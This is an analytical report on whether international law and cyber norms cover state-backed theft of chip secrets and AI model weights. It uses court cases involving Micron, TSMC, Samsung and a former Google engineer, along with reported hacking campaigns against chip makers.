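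Many delegations at the July session discussed AI, chiefly as something that makes attacks easier. The Netherlands said that language models help attackers find unknown software flaws, and EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service, warns that new models exploit such flaws almost as soon as someone discovers them. New Zealand wanted the forum to confine itself to AI's effects on cyber security and leave wider questions to other UN bodies. Pakistan complained that states increasingly use cyber tools for espionage, but did not single out commercial theft. In these statements, no delegation asked for a rule against stealing models or trade secrets.

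The delegations also disagreed about whether AI makes the 2015 list of norms out of date. One said the list should not be "set in stone", because AI is changing so quickly, and wanted the forum's thematic groups to propose additions. Brazil replied in effect that the norms had lasted because they describe actions rather than technologies, though it would accept new ones by consensus. Brazil's point suggests that a rule on theft need not mention AI. But the existing list does not cover stealing secrets, however broadly one reads it.

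The two thematic groups will meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). One will deal with specific security problems and the other with helping states build their defences. The African Union has asked for AI to be a priority in the first group. Either group can send draft recommendations to the full session, where a single determined objector can block them.

### Why international law permits spying

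No general treaty forbids peacetime espionage, and neither does customary international law. Custom is unwritten, and it forms only when states act consistently and believe the law requires them to. Governments imprison foreign spies under domestic law while employing their own.

The usual reference for cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by international lawyers convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. Under Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage by a state is not unlawful in itself, but the method may be. For example, if a spy service disables a factory's machines while searching for recipes, the damage may be unlawful even though the search is not. The manual does not bind governments. Most of the lawyers thought that the seriousness of a remote theft made no difference to whether it was lawful, but a few thought that one with very grave consequences, such as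 the theft of nuclear launch codes, could violate the victim's sovereignty, its exclusive authority over its own territory.

Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains why the theft of weights does not meet the usual legal tests. Under the manual, which most Western states broadly follow, an intrusion violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or a loss of function, or if it interferes with work that only governments do. Weight theft meets none of these conditions, because a company whose weights are stolen can still run its model. International law separately prohibits a state from intervening in another's affairs, but that rule requires coercion, and stealing weights does not force the victim's government to change any decision.

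The victim's options depend on whether the theft broke international law. If it did, the victim may take countermeasures to make the other state stop. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. If the theft was lawful, the victim can respond only with unfriendly acts that were already open to it, such as expelling diplomats or imposing some kinds of sanctions. Its allies can do the same, but Kurosaki points out that they would lack a shared legal finding on which to base a stronger joint response.

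### The argument from sovereignty

Some governments hold that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without causing damage. The African Union, which has 55 member states, holds that "any unauthorized access by a State" to digital infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful. Kurosaki says France takes the same view, and notes that a position paper Austria published in 2024 extends the argument to industrial cyber espionage. He asks why, if breaking into a chip maker's network violates sovereignty, breaking into an AI company's training infrastructure should be treated differently.

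This view would change the effect of the UN norms but not their text. A state's break-in at an AI company would be an internationally wrongful act, so norm (c) would apply to any government that knowingly let its territory be used for one. The victim would not have to prove commercial intent, because the unauthorised access would itself be the violation. For the same reason, the rule would forbid much more than the 2015 pledge does. It would cover the NSA's entry into Huawei's servers as well as a Chinese break-in at an American laboratory.

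States with large intelligence services have therefore been reluctant to accept sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain has said since 2018 that it does not recognise such a rule. The United States said in 2021 only that an operation might be unlawful "in certain circumstances". Japan accepts the rule but applies it only to operations with harmful effects, which leaves room for the operations against attackers' computers that its own cyber defence policy allows.

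Kurosaki believes that customary law is nevertheless moving towards the African Union's position. States keep spying, but he cites the International Court of Justice's *Nicaragua* judgment, under which a breach does not weaken a rule if the offender denies the conduct instead of claiming a right to it. China denied the theft of the US government's personnel records, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers reached many organisations through a software supplier.

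A denial is weak evidence, though, because a government has reasons to hide its spying whether or not it thinks the spying is unlawful. Victims' reactions also matter. A former director of the CIA and NSA called the personnel records theft "honorable espionage work". As long as the states that spy most react this way to being spied on, it is hard to say that they believe spying is banned.

AI could change their calculation, because governments that want to own AI systems also want legal protection for them. Kurosaki defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to develop and control AI systems, including their data, computing power and weights, free from foreign dependence or manipulation. By January 2026, CNAS had counted nearly 130 national projects with this aim in more than 50 countries. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on technology supply chains.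 Its signatories, which now number 24 and include Britain and Japan, promise to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Yet under the American and British legal positions, a rival that quietly copies a weight file may have done nothing unlawful.

Kurosaki also argues that weights differ from the stolen personnel records. The records gave China information about American officials, whereas a model is itself a capability that its holder can use. His claim that the victim "loses the capability" goes too far, since the developer keeps its copy and loses only exclusive control. But he is right that such a theft could matter more than most thefts of information. So far this has changed what the United States and Britain want to protect, but not their stated views of the law. Kurosaki does not urge Washington to adopt the African Union's position.

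### Trade secrets at the World Trade Organization

The TRIPS agreement is a binding treaty that deals directly with trade secrets. It sets minimum standards of intellectual property protection for members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the United States and China. Article 39 requires each member to give people and companies a way to stop others from acquiring, disclosing or using their secret information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Its conditions for protection match the usual definition of a trade secret, so it can cover the weights of an unreleased model and a chip maker's manufacturing recipes.

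Lawyers generally read the duty as territorial, because the article concerns the protection that a government provides within its own legal system. If a Chinese intelligence service copies a recipe from a server in California, the United States meets its duty by giving the owner a remedy under American law. China must offer foreign owners a remedy under Chinese law, but the article does not expressly forbid Chinese officials to steal secrets abroad. A broader reading is possible, since a government that steals from foreign companies undermines the purpose of the agreement, but it requires inferring a prohibition that the text does not state.

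Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement is more useful against a company that receives a stolen trade secret. Its footnote covers third parties who knew, or were grossly negligent in failing to know, that someone had obtained the secret dishonestly. If a Chinese manufacturer used a stolen chip recipe, the American owner should be able to sue it in China. If China denied foreign owners any effective remedy, the United States could complain to the WTO. This route works better for chip recipes than for model weights that an intelligence agency runs on its own computers.

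No government appears to have brought a WTO case over espionage. The territorial reading is only one of the likely reasons. A complainant would have to reveal evidence that its intelligence services might prefer to keep secret, and would invite questions about its own spying. The accused state could invoke the agreement's exception for essential security interests. The United States has long maintained that each state judges those interests for itself, so it could hardly deny China the same defence. Even winning might achieve little, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, and a losing state can stall a ruling by appealing to it.

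US actions in 2018 fit this explanation. Alongside the Trade Representative's findings that March, the United States filed a WTO complaint under TRIPS about China's technology licensing rules. It left out the alleged hacking and responded to that with tariffs instead.

### The UN cybercrime convention

The General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024. Once 40 states have ratified it, it will bind its parties, unlike the eleven norms. Each party must criminalize certain acts, including intentional unauthorized access to a computer system and the interception of private data. The parties must also help each other collect electronic evidence, and the convention provides a basis for extradition. A criminal gang that broke into a laboratory and sold its weights would therefore have fewer safe places to operate.

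The convention does not make stealing trade secrets an offence. It covers such thefts by criminalizing unauthorized access to computers, so it may not cover an employee who copies chip designs using a valid password. Prosecutors would then have to rely on national trade-secret laws, which vary.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime does little about theft by governments, because it requires states to punish individuals and does not regulate states' own intelligence operations. An officer who breaks into a foreign company on a government's orders may be acting legally under that country's law. If the victim's government requests evidence, the convention allows the officer's government to refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security. China signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not.

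## Chip secrets: Micron, TSMC and the intrusions into chip companies

Courts have examined thefts of chip secrets in more detail than thefts of AI models, so the chip cases are the better test of the G20 norm. To breach that norm, a country must conduct or support the theft, the thief must use information and communications technology, and the purpose must be to give companies an advantage. In the cases that reached a verdict, employees took the secrets. Most public information about hacking campaigns against chip companies comes from security firms, which rarely see where the stolen files go.

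### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Micron Technology is the only American maker of DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory. In 2018 it held 20 to 25 per cent of a market worth nearly $50 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage*. China had no DRAM technology of its own, and its government had publicly made developing it a national priority. Fujian Jinhua, a company funded entirely by the Chinese government, started up in February 2016 solely to design and make DRAM.

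Prosecutors alleged that Micron's secrets passed through a third company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese manufacturer that made chips to its customers' designs but did not make DRAM. Stephen Chen ran a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan until July 2015, when he left for UMC. There he arranged a deal under which Jinhua would pay UMC to develop DRAM technology and both companies would share the result. He also recruited former colleagues, including Kenny Wang, who allegedly downloaded more than 900 confidential files before leaving Micron and kept them on USB drives or in a personal cloud account.

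UMC admitted the core of this account when it pleaded guilty in October 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, UMC's IT department found Micron's files on the computer of another recruit, J.T. Ho. Stephen Chen then approved two "off network" laptops that let staff use the files without the IT department noticing. Kenny Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules, which set the minimum size and spacing of a chip's features. When Taiwanese investigators searched the offices, the two recruits asked a colleague to hide notes, USB drives and a laptop. Stephen Chen became president of Jinhua that same month and took charge of its memory factory.

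UMC paid a fine of $60 million, the second largest ever in an American criminal trade-secret case, and promised to help prosecute Jinhua. In return, the government dropped the charge of economic espionage and accepted a plea to theft of trade secrets, an offence that does not require a link to a foreign state. The plea established that UMC had stolen from Micron, but not what anyone at Jinhua had known.

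The US government had already punished Jinhua by then. On 30 October 2018, shortly before prosecutors made the indictment public, it put the company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The department justified the listing in *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) by saying that Jinhua's new factory threatened American suppliers of memory for military systems. The announcement mentions "likely U.S.-origin technology" but not theft. To list a company, the government needs only a reasonable belief that it poses a significant risk, not a conviction.

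### Why the court acquitted Jinhua

Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua of all charges on 27 February 2024 after a non-jury trial in San Francisco, as Xu (2024) reported in *Chinese Chipmaker Fujian Jinhua Is Cleared of IP Theft by US Court*. She found that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. She ruled orally, and Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) notes that her one-page written order does not give her reasons.

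Benefit to the Chinese state should have been the easy part of the case to prove. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, "instrumentality" or agent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* explains that an instrumentality can be any firm that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Jinhua fitted that definition, so a benefit to Jinhua counted as a benefit to the state.

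The prosecution failed to prove the link between Jinhua and the theft, even though the project's leader had become Jinhua's president. Without written reasons, it is unclear whether the judge doubted that Micron's secrets had reached Jinhua or that Jinhua's managers knew where they came from. The arrangement with UMC helped the defence in either case, because Jinhua had paid UMC for a technology and UMC's employees had done the stealing.

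An espionage charge can also fail because prosecutors cannot prove the required link to a foreign government. In August 2026 a federal judge overturned a former Google engineer's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge let his theft convictions stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). Long delays can also hurt a prosecution. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley, describes a case against foreign state-owned defendants in which the government won every dispute over jurisdiction and immunity but gave up before trial.

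Of the cases in this section, Micron's best fits the purpose the G20 norm forbids, since Jinhua existed only to make and sell memory chips. Downloading 900 files is arguably theft by means of information technology, even if Kenny Wang had a valid password. The case is again weakest on the state's role. American law treats a state-owned company as an instrument of its government, but the norm concerns what a "country" does, and a state can own the buyer without supporting the theft. Governments can make diplomatic accusations on weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs, but here China can point to an American judge's acquittal of Jinhua.

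In December 2023 Micron and Jinhua agreed to drop all claims against each other. China had barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure that May, citing cyber security, and Micron had promised to invest another 4.3 billion yuan in its Chinese packaging plant. A company that needs the Chinese market has good reason to settle, so a government that wants to enforce a norm may find its main witness unwilling to help.

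### TSMC and a supplier from a friendly country

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, and its two-nanometre process is among its newest. Chen Li-ming, the main thief in the case, had been an engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose Japanese parent makes equipment for chip factories. He wanted TSMC to buy more of that equipment for its most advanced production lines. From August 2023 he asked former colleagues how well the etching machines, which carve patterns into the surface of a wafer, performed in the two-nanometre process.

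*台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, describes how two TSMC engineers opened internal files on their work laptops and Chen Li-ming photographed the screens with his phone. A third, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database, so he logged in with the passwords of unsuspecting colleagues, photographed what he found and sent it on. Prosecutors said the pictures were meant to let Tokyo Electron evaluate and improve its machines, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

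TSMC noticed the unusual access and complained to the authorities on 8 July 2025. On 27 April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and the other two engineers to three and two. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) reports that Chen Wei-chieh had accessed data on an even newer process, which the court considered critical to TSMC's lead. Unlike the two engineers with shorter sentences, he had also not obtained TSMC's forgiveness. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last appeals on 30 July, according to *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

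The court also convicted Tokyo Electron Taiwan for supervising its employee poorly. It fined the company NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million within a year. A company executive had deleted some of the photographs but later told her employer, which informed the investigators. She received a suspended sentence.

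Nobody alleged that the Japanese government was involved, and the court found that Chen Li-ming had acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", as ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* reports. TSMC told the court that Tokyo Electron was a supplier, not a competitor, and that the secrets had not spread beyond Tokyo Electron and its Taiwanese unit. Tokyo Electron denied that it or the unit had organised the theft.

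The G20 norm does not cover this case, even though Japan belongs to the G20 and the theft had a commercial purpose, because no country conducted or supported the theft. Without state involvement, the norm would not apply even if a rival manufacturer had received the files and built a factory with them.

Governments usually discuss chip theft as something China does to the United States and its partners, but in the Tokyo Electron case, a salesman at a Japanese supplier had an ordinary business reason to want TSMC's data. If a stronger norm obliged states to stop companies on their territory from using stolen designs, Japan would have to police Tokyo Electron just as China would have to police CXMT. Taiwan's long sentences for people who helped a Japanese company also make it harder for Beijing to dismiss Taiwanese prosecutions as political. Tokyo Electron cooperated and settled, and the dispute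 ended quickly, perhaps because the company had an important customer to keep. A Chinese manufacturer with no business to lose in Taiwan has less reason to do the same.

### Samsung's memory recipe and CXMT

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is based in the eastern city of Hefei, whose government helped finance it. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won, more than $1 billion, on a process for making 18-nanometre DRAM. The process leaked to CXMT in 2016, according to 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야*, a report in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*. CXMT then mass-produced DRAM and won about 5 per cent of the world market. The newspaper puts the damage to South Korea at tens of trillions of won.

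A South Korean court has described the theft as planned. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap* reports that the court traced it to "Project Hefei", which obtained a 620-step manufacturing recipe, and puts CXMT's resulting market share at 10 per cent. A former Samsung engineer with almost three decades at the company testified that CXMT used the leaked technology to skip years of research (TechSpot (2026), *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*). In September 2026 a former Samsung manager, appealing against a long sentence, admitted for the first time that CXMT's process was Samsung's (채 (2026), *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*).

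The evidence on how CXMT benefited is much fuller than in the Micron case, although a defendant who confesses on appeal may be hoping for a shorter sentence, and the Korean courts were trying individuals, not the company. CXMT acquired the recipe and also hired people who had run Samsung's process and could adapt the steps to its own factory.

Smaller leaks are more haphazard. A former employee at the Chinese office of SK hynix, South Korea's other big memory maker, downloaded confidential documents from the company's server and printed or photographed them, according to Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm* (2026). The documents concerned image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in cameras. In *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, Wang (2026) of the trade publication Digitimes reports that the employee passed secrets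 to Chinese companies while seeking work at firms including Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon. The Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence. A job applicant can offer secrets without encouragement from a foreign state, and the G20 norm doesn't apply to such a case unless officials knowingly support the hiring.

In the CXMT case, the commercial purpose is clear, and the city government's money links the company to the state. But like Jinhua's state funding, that money is weak evidence of state involvement, because a city can invest in a chip company without supporting, or even knowing about, a plan to copy Samsung.

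### Recruited employees and the limits of "cyber theft"

Prosecutors in Seoul have said that one departing Samsung researcher avoided the company's security controls by copying hundreds of steps of the recipe into a notebook by hand. No ordinary reading of "theft using information and communications technology" covers pen and paper. The phrase plausibly covers the Micron files on USB drives, and arguably covers Chen Wei-chieh's use of other people's passwords, which is unauthorised access to a computer even though he was inside TSMC. It fits less well when an engineer opens a file he is entitled to read and a friend photographs the screen.

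These differences have little to do with the harm, since the 620 steps would have been as useful to CXMT on paper as on a drive. When prosecutors announced the Micron indictment, the FBI director, Christopher Wray, listed several ways in which he said China acquired American technology, with cyber intrusions separate from paying current or former employees for inside information. A government that gave up intrusions but kept recruiting insiders could keep its promise on hacking and still collect recipes. It might even recruit more people, since the rule would restrict only hacking.

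Removing the word "cyber" would cover more theft, but the broader rule would have to distinguish hiring engineers for their skill from hiring them for the documents they can bring. Engineers can lawfully change jobs and take their experience with them, and CXMT did nothing wrong merely by offering Samsung's staff higher pay. The best evidence of why someone was hired is usually in the new employer's files and private messages. The economic promise that the United States and China made alongside the 2015 pledge largely covers insiders, but it provides no way to settle such disputes, and neither South Korea nor Taiwan took part in drafting it.

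### Intrusions into chip companies

Hacking is the method that the G20 norm plainly covers, and one group has used it against the chip industry for years. In August 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft described a campaign against at least seven Taiwanese chip companies in 2018 and 2019 by hackers it named Chimera. They entered through the companies' remote-access systems, in some cases with stolen passwords. They then altered the server that checks logins so that it accepted a second password, known only to them, for any account, while employees' own passwords still worked. CyCraft called this technique a skeleton key. The hackers looked for source code, software development kits and chip designs.

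CyCraft attributed the campaign to hackers in China. Its evidence included operating notes in simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan generally does not. The hackers' working hours were weaker evidence, since Taipei and Beijing share a time zone. CyCraft did not name the victims and could not show which company, if any, had received the designs.

The same group, Chimera, also broke into NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars, payment cards and passports. It had access from late 2017 to early 2020, according to the newspaper *NRC*, which revealed the intrusion in November 2023. The hackers used account details leaked from other services, guessed passwords, and bypassed two-factor authentication by changing the phone numbers that received the codes. Every few weeks they returned for new material, which they uploaded in encrypted archives to ordinary cloud storage services.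 NXP learned of the intrusion only after investigators looking into a break-in at the airline Transavia found traffic leading to NXP's network.

NXP acknowledged that some intellectual property was stolen but said it had suffered no material damage because the designs were too complex to copy easily. That may be true, but NXP also had an interest in reassuring customers and investors. If a victim reports no serious loss, its government has little basis for a complaint, and the attacker can reasonably expect to face no consequences.

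The purpose of the NXP intrusion is hard to judge from what is known of Chimera's other work. Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that investigated the group's intrusions, found that Chimera sought airlines' passenger records as well as chip makers' designs. Passenger records help an intelligence service follow people's movements, which is a traditional state purpose. Chip designs could help a Chinese manufacturer, but NXP's chips also protect passports and payments, so an intelligence service might want the designs to find weaknesses. China could therefore call the NXP intrusion espionage for state purposes if it ever admitted to it.

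The most recent campaign used simpler means. The American security company Proofpoint reported in July 2025 that three groups had sent deceptive emails to Taiwan's chip industry between March and June. One group posed as graduates looking for work and emailed recruiters from hijacked university accounts, with attachments that installed malware. Another posed as an investment firm and approached financial analysts who cover Taiwanese chip companies. The third sent false security warnings linking to a fake login page that could capture passwords. Proofpoint connected the activity to China's goal of making its own chips and depending less on foreign suppliers, especially under export controls.

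These emails were attempts to gain access, and Proofpoint did not show that any designs were stolen. It described the groups as "China-aligned", a term security companies use when a group's targets and methods fit Chinese interests. The term does not establish that the Chinese government ordered or paid for the work. On the public evidence, the campaign was a warning rather than a breach of the norm. The interest in financial analysts is also ambiguous, since their research could be useful to an investor, a manufacturer or a ministry planning industrial policy.

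Chimera's campaigns most closely match the method the norm prohibits, while the Micron and CXMT cases most closely match the purpose it prohibits. In the insider cases, courts could trace the secrets to a company, but the link between the thief and a government remained weak. The scale and targets of the intrusions suggest that a state was involved, but no company has been publicly identified as having profited. Victims could partly fill this gap by giving investigators their network records early and watching for their designs in competitors' products. NXP did not announce the intrusion into its network when it discovered it, which made it harder for other companies to help.

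### How Taiwan and South Korea tightened their laws

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to create two offences for taking trade secrets in "national core key technologies", a government list that includes the manufacture of chips at 14 nanometres or below. Anyone who takes such a secret for a foreign state, mainland China or an organisation that either controls faces five to twelve years in prison. Anyone who takes one for use outside Taiwan faces three to ten years, and prosecutors need not identify any government. The law could therefore apply to Chen Li-ming, whose secrets went to a Japanese company. Employers are also liable unless they did enough to prevent the crime. In the same year, Taiwan began requiring people who work on core technologies with government money to get permission before travelling to China.

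In July 2026 prosecutors charged four former TSMC employees in the first case involving China under the law's harsher offence, according to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026). *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that one of them, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 confidential documents, and that the case grew out of an inquiry into an espionage network with suspected links to the Chinese military. If prosecutors can prove those links, the trial may connect an insider to a state, which the Micron case did not do. A link to the military might also help China argue that the secrets served national defence.

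South Korea has its own list of core technologies, which includes advanced memory manufacturing, and has focused on what prosecutors must prove. Until July 2025, they had to show that a defendant leaked a technology with the aim of having it used abroad. Now they only have to show that the defendant knew it would be used abroad, which is easier to prove when an engineer takes a job at CXMT and brings documents along. The change also raised the maximum fine for leaking a core technology from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won.

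유 reports that 90 per cent of South Koreans favour stricter punishment, and contrasts the estimated damage from the Samsung leak with a sentence of six years and four months. Dexter reported in *Битва за технологии памяти обостряется* in September 2026 that South Korea was introducing prison terms of up to 30 years for espionage. The old offence applied only to spying for an enemy state, which in practice meant North Korea, so prosecutors had to use technology and trade-secret laws against people who sold secrets to Chinese companies. They will probably keep using those laws in most cases, because an espionage charge would again require them to link a company such as CXMT to a foreign government. Neither country can easily arrest an engineer who has already moved to China.

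## Model weights: the Google trade-secret conviction and the security of AI laboratories

In the best-documented theft from an AI developer, much as in the chip cases, an employee took secrets, many of them about chips, and hoped to use them in China. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer for the data centres where the company trains and runs its AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors did not allege that he took any model's weights.

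### What Ding took

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that work as one machine. Google buys some of these chips and designs others, called tensor processing units. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft* says the stolen secrets described systems built with both kinds of chip, a custom network card, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that turns thousands of them into a supercomputer. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) adds that Google wanted some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia chips.

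The Justice Department counted more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts all the material taken at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages.

These documents are closer to manufacturing instructions than to a weight file, since nobody could use them to run Google's Gemini model. Copying the chips would require a factory. The management software could be copied without one, and Ding planned to build a business on software of that kind.

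The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) names two Chinese companies. In June 2022, weeks after the copying began, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups. An affiliate of MiraclePlus later took 7 per cent of Zhisuan. In November 2023 Ding sent colleagues a document saying that they knew Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

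### How Google found the copying

Google logged employees' file transfers, restricted access to sensitive documents and compared login locations with door-badge use. Ding's job gave him access to documents about the data centres. He copied their contents into another program on his work laptop before uploading them, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files while in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had destroyed his copies, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. On three days that month, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door to make it look as if he were in California.

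Google learned on 29 December that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network activity history and found the uploads, which had begun more than 19 months earlier. Ding had already resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January.

The evidence had been in Google's records since May 2022, but until the conference nobody had a strong reason to review one engineer's history. Ding was discovered because he sought investors in public, which an intelligence service that had recruited him would have told him not to do.

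### What the jury had to find about China

The espionage charges against Ding, like the one against Jinhua, required proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state. Before the trial, Ding asked the court to dismiss those charges, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June 2025. He held that the law does not require a government to have taken part, or the thief to have handed over the secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Even a reputational or strategic benefit could be enough, but it had to go to the Chinese government, not just to China as a country or to Ding himself.

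The comment to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction does not fit this reading well, because it recommends the instruction for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". The comment is guidance for judges and does not change the statute, but defendants can cite it to argue for a narrower offence.

On Chhabria's reading, the offence depends on the thief's intent. An engineer who steals files in the hope of selling computing services to a Chinese city commits economic espionage, even if no Chinese official knows of him. The G20 norm applies to the conduct of governments, and China would not have breached it in this case. So even if all fourteen verdicts had stood, they would not have established that Beijing conducted or supported the theft.

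Prosecutors did have evidence linking Ding's plans to the Chinese state. An internal Zhisuan memo from December 2023 described plans to offer services to government agencies and universities, and an investor presentation cited national policies that favour AI. Ding also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The Justice Department said he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop a supercomputer and custom chips.

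The talent programme is the closest the case comes to state support. According to prosecutors, China uses such programmes to reward people who bring home research done abroad. These rewards could encourage theft while letting officials say they had not "knowingly" supported it, a defence the pledge's wording allows. But Ding applied more than seven months after the main series of uploads ended, so his application cannot show that the state was behind them.

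### Why the espionage convictions fell

The dates were also why the espionage verdicts were overturned. Prosecutors had based their theft case on uploads from May 2022 to spring 2023, but their evidence that Ding meant to work with state bodies came from autumn 2023 and later. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese government.

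Prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. By then he did have state customers in mind. But Chhabria did not think prosecutors had told the jury that this download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed this "with a few sentences" at trial.

On 29 June Chhabria denied Ding a full acquittal and a new trial but deferred the espionage question, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he threw out the seven espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government". The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government".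 He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent to benefit a state.

Each theft conviction carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In Taiwan, by contrast, the main thief in the TSMC case received ten years.

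The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing against his conviction. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, a lower standard that does not require a connection to the Chinese state. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stealing secrets and promised unspecified countermeasures, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports.

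### Why the public record shows no stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no such case appears to have come to light since. Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023 an unknown person posted Meta's LLaMA model online, shortly after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. Both leaks are known because someone published the files, whereas an intelligence agency would keep stolen weights to itself.

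A little arithmetic shows how little the silence reveals. Suppose that a developer has a 30 per cent chance of discovering a theft of weights by a capable state, and that a theft once discovered has a 30 per cent chance of becoming public. These figures are only illustrative. A theft would then have a 9 per cent chance of reaching the public record and a 91 per cent chance of staying out of it. Someone who began by thinking it as likely as not that one theft had occurred should, after hearing nothing, lower that estimate to

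0.5 × 0.91 ÷ (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5) ≈ 0.48.

The lack of public reports lowers the estimated probability of a theft from 50 to 48 per cent. Even if five thefts had occurred, each with the same independent chance of becoming public, there would still be a 62 per cent chance that none had been reported.

The chance of discovery may well be low. Google took 19 months to find uploads by an amateur, and NXP took longer to discover its intruders. Companies that discover a theft may keep quiet about it, as NXP did. Governments that learn of a theft through their own spying may say nothing, because an accusation could reveal how they know.

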